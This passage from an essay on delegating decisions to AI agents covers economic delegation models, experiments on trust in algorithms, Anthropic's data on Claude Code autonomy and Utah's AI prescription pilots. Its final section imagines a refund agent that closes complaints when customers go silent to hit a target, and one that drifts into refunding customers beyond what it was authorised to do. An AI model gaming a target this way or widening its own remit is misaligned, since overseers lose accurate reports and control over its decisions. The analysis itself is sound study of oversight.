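The least adaptable agent should handle only the furniture disputes, the middle one damaged goods as well, and the most adaptable one all three classes. So adaptability widens the range of decisions worth delegating, even though the agent's bias hasn't changed. The order may look odd, because the agent gets the most varied cases first. The reason is that a fixed rule already does well on late deliveries, while it does badly on furniture, where even a mediocre agent is an improvement. (This compares the agent only with a rule. If an employee is available, she may be a better choice for the furniture.)

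Adaptation can also increase the bias. An agent that saves notes about which customers thanked it may learn that generous refunds please customers. Suppose that *r* rises to 0.9 but *b* rises from 0.2 to 0.35. The loss from the bias roughly triples, from 0.04 to 0.1225, and only the furniture disputes remain worth delegating. For the other two classes, *V* is below 0.1225, so more adaptability could not make full discretion better than the rule. A cap would recover some of the loss, but the retailer would have to know that the bias had grown. If it measured only how well the agent distinguished one case from another, it would see the improvement and miss the increase in bias.

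A more discerning agent isn't always better, even when its bias stays the same. Anesi and Seidmann show that, for intermediate biases, a principal can do better with an "amateur", who can't tell some cases apart, than with an equally biased expert. In the refund example, suppose an agent with a bias of 0.2 can tell only whether the right refund is below or above half the price, and may refund either 0.25 or 0.75. In the lower half of cases the right refund averages 0.25, so the agent would like to pay 0.45. That is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it pays 0.25. In the upper half it pays 0.75. Both are the choices the retailer would want it to make.

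The bias never affects the amateur's choice, and the average loss is 0.0208, compared with 0.0293 for an expert with the same bias under the best cap. Giving the expert the amateur's two options doesn't help, because the expert would pay 0.75 whenever the right share exceeded 0.3. A short menu of widely spaced options can neutralise a moderate bias, but only if the agent can't pick out the borderline cases.

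### When a person could decide instead

For many decisions, the realistic alternative to an agent is an employee. Suppose she wants exactly what the retailer wants and tracks a share *h* of the variance. Her attention costs *k* per case, measured in the same units as the errors. Her total loss is then (1 − *h*)*V* + *k*, so the agent is the better choice when *b*² is smaller than (*r* − *h*)*V* + *k*.

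The agent can be the better choice even when it is less accurate. For damaged goods, where *V* is 0.10, suppose the employee tracks 0.8 of the variance and the agent tracks 0.6, with a bias of 0.2. The loss from errors is then 0.02 with the employee and 0.08 with the agent. The retailer should still use the agent if the employee's attention costs more than 0.06 per case, which is plausible for a $30 lamp but not for a $4,000 table. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, where people delegate some decisions to machines even though human input would improve them. Slides for the paper (2017) add that human judgement may get worse as one person has to cover more kinds of situation. A growing workload would then favour the machine in two ways, by raising *k* and lowering *h*.

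Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the principal's time a scarce resource with no price, which makes its use easy for companies to overlook. They argue that activities that take a lot of it should have to meet a higher standard of profitability. They also predict that a principal should keep decisions on subjects she already knows well from experience, because she gains little from a subordinate's research.

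Their central distinction is between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does, and their aims aren't too far apart, she does better to accept his proposal than to risk choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority but not formal authority. The employee who clicks yes to 300 refunds a day is in the principal's position. She may be lazy, but she may also have correctly concluded that she has no time to learn enough about any one case to improve on the agent's proposal.

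Aghion and Tirole's main argument for handing over formal authority as well is that it encourages initiative, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. This argument applies strongly to the people who work alongside software, but hardly to the software itself, which reads a complaint without any incentive.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to show this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their version, the AI wants what the principal wants and the human has preferences of her own, the reverse of the refund example. The AI finds the best option with some probability. The human learns about the options only if she makes an effort, and she makes less effort the more often the AI will decide anyway, which Athey and colleagues call falling asleep at the wheel.

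The effect can be large enough that the company would do better without the AI. In a simple version of the model, the human's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the company as the best one. Without an AI, she investigates every case and the company gets 0.9. If an AI that finds the best option 30% of the time has final authority, the human investigates successfully in only 70% of cases, and the company gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.74. The company is better off with the AI only if the AI finds the best option more than about 89% of the time.

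Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, so that the human stays alert. It may even prefer an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the human dislikes enough to do the work herself. They derive these recommendations from a model and don't test them on real workers. The recommendations depend on how strongly human effort responds to the quality of the AI. If it responds weakly, the company is better off with a better AI. And if the AI finds the best option often enough, or the human's preferences are far enough from the company's, the AI should decide, no matter how hard the human would have worked.

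Some decisions need less human attention. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without approval and the principal can intervene later at a cost. The principal then overrules the subordinate only when the loss is large enough to justify that cost. This suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as refusing a small refund, but not those that are hard to reverse, such as emailing every customer.

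### Hidden bias, rare disasters and an agent nobody can fire

All these calculations assume that the principal knows *b*. A retailer often won't, because measuring it requires judging what the right refund would have been in each case. Uncertainty about *b* also raises the expected loss for a given average bias, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. If an agent is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.4, the average is 0.2, but the expected loss from bias is 0.08, compared with 0.04 for an agent whose bias is certain to be 0.2.

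The retailer may not need to identify the bias to limit the damage. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that when a principal dislikes large errors strongly enough, the best policy is a single cap for all agents, whatever their preferences. If large errors matter less to her, she gains by offering different terms of discretion and seeing which the agent picks. Either way, she needs some idea of how large the bias might be to decide where to set the cap.

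Squared errors also describe rare, severe losses poorly. Suppose an agent saves $2 of staff time per refund, but once in 100,000 cases it emails the customer database to a stranger, at a cost of $1 million. That loss averages $10 per case, five times what the agent saves, yet a model that scores only the size of refunds would leave it out. In an earlier version of his paper, Dessein (2000) notes that the value of delegation depends partly on how averse the principal is to risk. A retailer that could not survive the $1 million loss should therefore count it as worse than $10 per case. Better judgement about refunds would not prevent this loss, so denying the agent access to the database would be more useful.

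Another objection is that companies control employees' bias partly through bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal, and software has no salary or job to lose. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale. Training by rewards resembles an incentive scheme, but the developer usually runs it, not the retailer. The rewards also have to describe what the principal wants, which Athey and colleagues point out is difficult to define and put into digital form.

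Kolt's objection is serious for the part of economics that relies on pay, but much less so for the theory of limited discretion. Holmström's delegation model excludes payments between principal and agent, and Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes a subordinate who doesn't respond to money. A cap at 0.9 of the price works on an agent that can't be rewarded or punished, as long as it can't bypass the cap.

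A company can also test software extensively and then copy it, which it can't do with an employee. A retailer could have an agent decide 10,000 old refund cases before using it, far more than any applicant for a clerk's job would decide in an interview. If the agent's errors in single cases typically vary by about 0.3, the retailer could estimate its average bias to within about 0.006. After 25 decisions by a new clerk, it would know her bias only to within about 0.12. The retailer could then use the tested agent for every complaint, whereas each new clerk would have a different bias.

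This works well against hidden bias, at least where the retailer can say what the right decision was in the old cases, but poorly against rare disasters. A test of 10,000 cases would miss a one-in-100,000 failure about 90% of the time, and the retailer would then copy the flaw along with everything else. The retailer would also have to repeat the test whenever the agent changed.

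## How people decide whether to let a machine choose

People may decide whether to let a machine choose based on a mistake it made recently or because they dread making the choice themselves. Few people who hand over a decision estimate the machine's bias first. Psychologists and economists have studied what influences these decisions in experiments, most of which compare a machine with a human who could do the same job.

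### Mistakes that people can see

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in 2015, according to *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020). In the 2015 study, participants had to rely entirely on either an algorithm's forecasts or human judgement. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, tended to choose the human even when the human was less accurate.

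These participants rated algorithms above humans at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but far below humans at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect an algorithm's errors to persist but see a person's as temporary.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. In several numerical forecasting tasks, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's.

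Both findings can be true, because Logg's participants chose before they had seen how the algorithm performed. Dietvorst's control group hadn't seen an algorithm's forecasts either, and their results were similar to Logg's. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in 2019 that aversion weakens when people regard a task as objective, and some studies that found aversion used subjective tasks such as recommending jokes. Other studies compared the algorithm with the participant's own judgement. People tend to discount anybody's advice in favour of their own opinion, so what looks like distrust of machines in these studies can reflect that general tendency.

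Aversion also requires that people notice the error. Berger and colleagues cite work from 1999 in which people kept agreeing with an expert system's incorrect advice. A retailer's staff would quickly notice if a refund agent paid ten times the price of a lamp, but if it were slightly too strict about hospital stays, they might never notice and keep trusting it.

### Watching an algorithm improve

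If people reject algorithms because they think algorithms can't learn, showing them one that learns should make them more willing to use it. Berger and colleagues tested this on 452 American crowdworkers, who imagined managing a call centre.

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, forecast the number of calls on a given day from six facts, such as the day of the week and recent sales. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth forecast, and its accuracy determined their bonus.

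In the ninth round, each participant made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. The adviser was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software". Some participants had never seen the adviser's work. Others had followed it through the practice rounds, where its errors either stayed around 5.5% or fell steadily from 12% to 4.5%. The expert and the software made identical errors.

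The researchers measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far a participant moved towards the adviser's forecast. Someone who first said 5,000 calls, saw a forecast of 6,000 and settled on 5,700 gave the advice a weight of 70%. The average weights were:

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Industry expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Errors without improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
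| Errors with steady improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Participants who had seen the software make errors without improving gave it much less weight than those who had not seen it perform. When the software visibly improved, most of that difference disappeared. People were rewarding the improvement itself, since the improving software was less accurate over the eight rounds, with an average error of 6.3%, and only matched the other software by the last round. A company that judges its agent this way could come to prefer a product that started badly over one that was good from the beginning.

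In the table, the gap between the unfamiliar expert and the unfamiliar software was not statistically significant, and the gap between the expert and the software that didn't improve was only marginally significant.

It is also debatable whether giving the familiar software less weight was a mistake. In a pretest, people's own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average, the same as those of the adviser that didn't improve. When two forecasts are equally accurate, it is usually best to average them, which means giving the adviser's forecast a weight of 50%. By that standard, participants trusted the unknown software too much and the familiar software slightly too little. However, they did penalize the software more than the expert for the same errors.

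Berger and colleagues had the machine improve steadily, but they point out that real machine learning can get worse for a while. Their participants also kept the final say. A manager who gives a forecast a weight of 64% may still refuse to let the software set staffing by itself.

### Choosing a machine over another person

People often delegate too little to other people, partly because they dislike losing control. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) reports three studies in which participants preferred delegating to AI rather than to a human, especially when the decision involved losses.

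Candrian and Scherer connect this preference to research on *social risk*, the risk of depending on what another person chooses to do. Many people dislike social risk more than an equal risk from chance, and the *social risk premium* is the extra return they demand for accepting it. For example, someone might accept a gamble with a 50% chance of winning if a coin decides but insist on 60% if a stranger decides, a premium of ten percentage points. If people don't suspect an AI of selfishness or carelessness, they will demand a smaller premium to delegate to it.

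The third study fits this explanation. When the delegate's decision process was transparent, people delegated more to humans but not to AI, perhaps because transparency reassured those who had doubted the human's motives. But an AI without selfish motives can still be biased.

Results from finance are similar. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, an online experiment by Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, members of the public acting as clients preferred to delegate investments to algorithms rather than to finance professionals. But Leyer and Schneider found in 2019 that managers were less willing to delegate strategic decisions to an AI than to another person. The task may again explain the difference, since an investment has a measurable return and a strategy is harder to score.

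People may react badly when a decision that affects them is delegated. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a game in which lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, and the drop was larger with an algorithm, although the monetary incentives were the same. The borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have put in little effort. Similarly, customers might feel less loyal to a retailer if an agent rather than a person handles their refund, which would reduce the benefit of delegating.

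### When the decision is a moral one

People are generally more averse to algorithms when a decision is moral. Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the outcome was good. The researchers attributed this to a belief that machines lack a complete mind, one that can both think and feel.

Respondents in such studies mostly judge hypothetical cases as observers. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, instead gave 5,639 participants in two experiments a real decision. The options were a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. In the standard version, the mosquito net donation went ahead unless the participant intervened. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

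Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to a delegate. If they did, they would never learn the result. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an AI they knew nothing else about. Most people kept the decision in both cases. In the first experiment, with 800 participants who were mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

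The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the donation was real, participants delegated to the AI more often (29.7% against 25.9%) but to a human less often (15.9% against 20.7%). Hüholt and Szech conclude that people use AI to escape responsibility, and that they convince themselves it is good at moral decisions. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its capability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases.

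The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so earlier attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain the difference. The effect is small, though. Another possible explanation is that participants see an AI that makes real donations as more competent, because they assume researchers wouldn't use a bad one.

The reasons people gave are also ambiguous. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and 19% wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. Either people sincerely thought the AI was more competent, or it gave them a more respectable excuse for delegating. The AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated those participants and did not offer the superior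 judgement that some people expected.

Unlike Candrian and Scherer, Hüholt and Szech found no effect of losses. Participants were about as likely to delegate when they had to choose which donation to destroy. The loss fell on children far away, and people may worry less about a delegate letting them down when they have nothing to lose themselves.

Other experiments also suggest that delegation makes selfishness easier. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give someone gave less than people who didn't. Prosocial people involved it more often than selfish people, so the lower payments probably aren't just due to who chose the AI. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues likewise found, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, that people requested cheating more often when they could give a machine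 a broad goal instead of exact instructions.

### Delegating in a group

Delegation may also make people more cooperative. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. Players keep what they have left if the pot reaches 120 units; otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything.

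When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. In another version, each participant picked one of five simple programs to play for them, and 13 of 15 groups succeeded. When participants set the program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 groups did. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a program works as a commitment device because its owner can't stop contributing out of anger or fear halfway through the game.

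The evidence for this is weak. If delegation made no difference, a gap in success at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The groups without delegation also came from an earlier experiment, and the researchers required participants in the other groups to delegate. Most of these participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves next time, though those who had set their program's rules were less reluctant to delegate again.

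In 2025, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran a larger version with 460 people in groups of four and a 50% risk of loss (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*). When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units, groups that delegated contributed more but were no more successful. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with about half of those that delegated.

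Many delegating groups narrowly missed the target because nobody could correct a program during the game. A person who sees in the last round that the pot is two units short can add them, but a fixed program does so only if its owner planned for it. A more adaptable agent could make up the difference, but it might also stop contributing when the others did, and then it would no longer work as a commitment device.

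Experiments with language-model agents could show which effect is stronger. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes a research programme by Terrucha and Köbis, designed for 3,200 participants. It compares agents ranging from rule-based systems to LLMs in four social dilemmas. Participants decide for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate. Comparing the last two conditions should help separate the effect of delegating from differences between people who choose to delegate and those who don't.

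### From the laboratory to the workplace

These experiments isolate causes well. Berger and colleagues could keep an adviser's forecasts identical and change only its label, which a company could hardly do with its staff. But the percentages are much less likely to carry over to the workplace.

Some differences from the experiment would make delegation more common at work. Participants who kept the donation decision had 20 seconds to make it, so delegating saved them almost no time. An employee with 300 refunds to approve saves hours by delegating them. She may also have little choice if her manager has already installed the agent.

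Other differences between the experiments and the workplace would make delegation less common at work. Participants who delegated a donation never learned the outcome and had no employer to answer to. An accountant whose agent pays the wrong supplier will find out, and may lose her job. Berger and colleagues warn that their results don't represent how people rely on an algorithm for highly consequential decisions.

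Most of these experiments also last only a few minutes, whereas an employee may work with the same agent for months and gradually stop checking it. Researchers can track that change in usage data, but the data is less useful for explaining why it happens.

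## How an agent's authority grows in use, and why it is hard to take back

An agent that does well tends to get more freedom, often without anyone planning it. Suppose the retailer's refund agent gets through its first three months without a serious complaint. The employee who approves refunds above $200 starts to skim them. Her manager notices that she rarely changes anything, so he raises the limit to $500, and a month later he also lets the agent handle disputes over custom-made furniture. If those go well, people check the agent's work even less.

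Each step looks reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from easier work than the agent is about to get. Three months of decisions about cracked lamps are a poor test of how it will handle custom-made wardrobes. Even if 250 checked decisions contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Once checking gets lighter, the record may stay clean partly because fewer errors are caught.

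### Growing trust in a coding agent

The most detailed data on this loop comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic could follow users of Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software, through whole sessions. It saw only single tool calls, such as one file edit or one email, from agents that other companies build on its models, and it analysed a random sample of 998,481 of these calls.

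Claude Code by default requires the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve every step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The interruption rates don't show whether this oversight is adequate.

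The longest turns also got longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model. This suggests that people gave the agent more time not only because the models had improved, but also because of growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The curve is a seven-day average, and users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a jump in capability could still produce a smooth rise in use.

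Anthropic can't separate these causes. A better model may shorten turns by finishing the same job sooner, while harder jobs lengthen them, and its data captures only the net result. The comparison between new and experienced users is also limited to people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start.

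Anthropic's data on its own staff provide a closer test of the loop. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These changes fit the loop, but better models could have caused both. For other companies' agents, humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. That also fits the loop, but a simpler explanation is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

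Most of this activity was fairly harmless. Only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. About 80% of the sampled calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

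Anthropic was also measuring its own product. It concluded that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and it advised governments against requiring approval of every action. Both positions suit a company that sells agents. But it reported that the longest turns had become somewhat shorter since mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

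A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

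The tasks also became more valuable. Anthropic estimated what each would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the shares spent operating software, analysing data and writing documents all grew. This is the best evidence for the last step of the loop, though a valuable task isn't necessarily a hard one and the price estimates are coarse. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of the activity and presumably the most autonomous.

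A typical instruction from an expert set off about twelve actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. People who know exactly what they want can safely ask for more at once, so longer delegation isn't simply a sign of carelessness.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah regulators have written the loop into contracts. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, and one waiver lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

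The agent may renew prescriptions for only 192 listed drugs, ranging from vitamin E to antidepressants and blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and they must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The pilot began in January 2026. The state has since approved others, including one in which a company called Legion renews prescriptions and one in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla's system scans the patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. In all three pilots the doctors' checking gets lighter in stages:

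| Pilot | What the AI may decide | Doctor checks before sending | Doctor checks afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of 192 listed drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | Renewals | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% required | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | First prescriptions of eight acne treatments | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |

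Nolla's system makes a harder kind of decision than Doctronic's, because no doctor has already chosen the drug, yet it needs fewer checks before it can act alone. The low risk of acne cream is a fair reason for requiring fewer. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another pilot, from Expect Fitness, that goes beyond drugs. Its system assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Physical therapists review the plans at first.

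Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the rest, the doctor wanted more information. Counting a second doctor's opinion raises the agreement rate to 97%. If the two pilots count agreement the same way, both figures are below the 98% that the Utah Department of Commerce requires of Legion. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with the system as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

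The company already hopes to expand what the system can do. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more. The other founder hopes to add new drugs to the list, possibly including the weight-loss and diabetes drugs known as GLP-1s. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious, and quotes Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warning of "scope creep". Once an institution has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than the system faced at the start.

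Utah can take the authority back by ending the Doctronic agreement, which it may do at any time and for any reason. But when 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension in April, the state refused. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That argument no longer holds once the system sends renewals by itself, and more patients will rely on it by then. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, so a partial withdrawal is possible, at least while the pilot is small.

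### Skills that fade

Taking a decision back requires somebody who can still make it well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), using data from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They compared only examinations that experienced doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

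The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. For example, the doctors were performing many more colonoscopies by then, and fatigue may have made them miss more. The AI also wasn't an agent, since the doctor still carried out every examination. If an agent takes over the whole task, people get no practice at all and would probably lose at least as much skill, but this study can't show how much.

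When an employee loses skill, an agent looks better by comparison even though it has not improved. In the earlier example of damaged goods, the agent was worth using only if the employee's attention cost more than 0.06 per case. If she gets out of practice and becomes no better than the agent at telling cases apart, the threshold falls to 0.04. A manager who compares the two at that point will find good reason to keep the agent, partly because using it has put her out of practice.

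A profession can also lose skill by training fewer people. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035 and calls AI a bridge to a new model of care. The shortage is a strong argument for the pilots, but in ten years there may also be too few doctors to resume handling the renewals.

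Not every lost skill matters. In Anthropic's second study, people from other occupations did nearly as well as software professionals when they produced code with the agent, reaching verified success in 29% of sessions compared with 34% for the professionals. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. When a session ran into trouble, people the model rated as experts in the task still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. An accountant can probably forget how to write a spreadsheet macro without much harm, but if she forgets how deposits work, she can't take over from the invoice agent or direct it properly.

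### Competitors who delegate

Suppose two retailers each handle 10,000 complaints a month, at $4 each with staff and $1 each with an agent. One of them discovers that its agent wrongly refuses customers who don't argue. Going back to staff would cost it an extra $30,000 a month, while its rival, which uses the same agent, would have no added cost. Few customers would notice the improvement, because it would help people who hadn't argued when they were refused. Both retailers might prefer that neither used the agent for such cases, but neither wants to stop first.

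The price differences in Utah are large enough to create this kind of pressure. HealthDay reports that Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicine, while a typical visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. States may also feel pressure, because one that tightened its limits might lose a company's business to a neighbouring state. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes for relaxing rules.

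Competition doesn't always favour delegation. A retailer whose agent makes obvious mistakes will lose customers to one that kept its staff. Delegation can also benefit customers, as when cheap prescription renewals reach patients who would otherwise go without. Competitive pressure to delegate does harm mainly when the agent's errors are hard to see, appear late or affect someone other than the buyer. In those cases, a rule that binds every competitor makes it much easier to withdraw authority from an agent, since no company falls behind by obeying the rule.

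### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and people can strike, quit, protest or refuse to pay. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions lose some of their reason to respond to people. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and each decision to replace people with AI can be sensible for whoever makes it.

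The losses may also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws in ways that make it easier to replace more workers. A single retailer can rehire its staff, but citizens would find it hard to insist on taking authority back from agents, because they may have little to bargain with once the state no longer needs their labour and taxes.

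One objection is that people have rights that don't depend on being useful. Pensioners no longer work, yet they vote, own property and often do well out of public spending. This objection is strong for a society in which some people don't work, but much weaker for one in which hardly anybody's work is needed, because pensioners live in states that still depend on younger taxpayers. Oil-rich countries are a closer comparison. Political scientists have long argued that governments which live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception, and it had a well-established democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive after a state stops depending on its citizens if they are in place early.

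Even well-behaved AI could neglect people who have no powerful agent working for them, because an agent that faithfully serves its principal may serve a company or a ministry. This weakens another possible objection, that people could instruct their own agents to defend their interests. A more serious weakness is that the theory assumes AI will replace most human labour, not just some tasks, and that institutions will fail to adjust over what may be decades. Nobody has tested either assumption, and it is hard to say what evidence in the next few years would count against the theory.

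So far, adoption outside software has been slow. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's first study came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Code is easy to test, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take as much expertise as doing it. Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months, so either fewer than 250 patients had gone through the system or the state was not yet satisfied. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Slow adoption gives a hospital time to make sure its doctors keep their skills and a regulator time to set a pass mark, and both are easier to do before patients depend on the system.

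## How agents come to make decisions nobody meant to delegate

In Utah's prescription pilots, written agreements state what the software may decide. Agents can also end up making decisions that no agreement mentions. This can happen when a principal sets a broad goal and leaves the means to the agent, or when the agent changes after the principal has approved it.

Suppose the retailer tells its refund agent to halve the number of open complaints by Friday. The agent could investigate complaints faster, but it could also mark a complaint as resolved whenever the customer hasn't replied for a day. Somebody ought to decide whether silence counts as satisfaction, but nobody at the retailer has.

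Or suppose the instructions stay the same, but the agent has learned from its notes that refunds please customers. Within months it is refunding people who only asked where their parcel was. The $200 limit still applies, but the retailer never decided to give refunds to these customers.

### Leaving the means to the machine

People sometimes leave the means open because it suits them not to know. Köbis and colleagues tested this with a game in which participants watched ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent per point reported, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it:

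| Who reported the rolls | What the participant specified | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | What to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | A point on a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

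In the first study, with 597 participants, those in the machine conditions had to delegate. In the second, with 801, they could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Their honesty was much the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the *moral cost* of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. The vaguer the instruction, the easier it is to deny having wanted the result. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid the discomfort, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she never asked for a false report.

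The 15% figure needs care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. Their choices weren't random, though. Between a third and a half chose the most profitable setting, and the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. The dial may exaggerate how many people wanted to cheat, but it probably doesn't create the effect.

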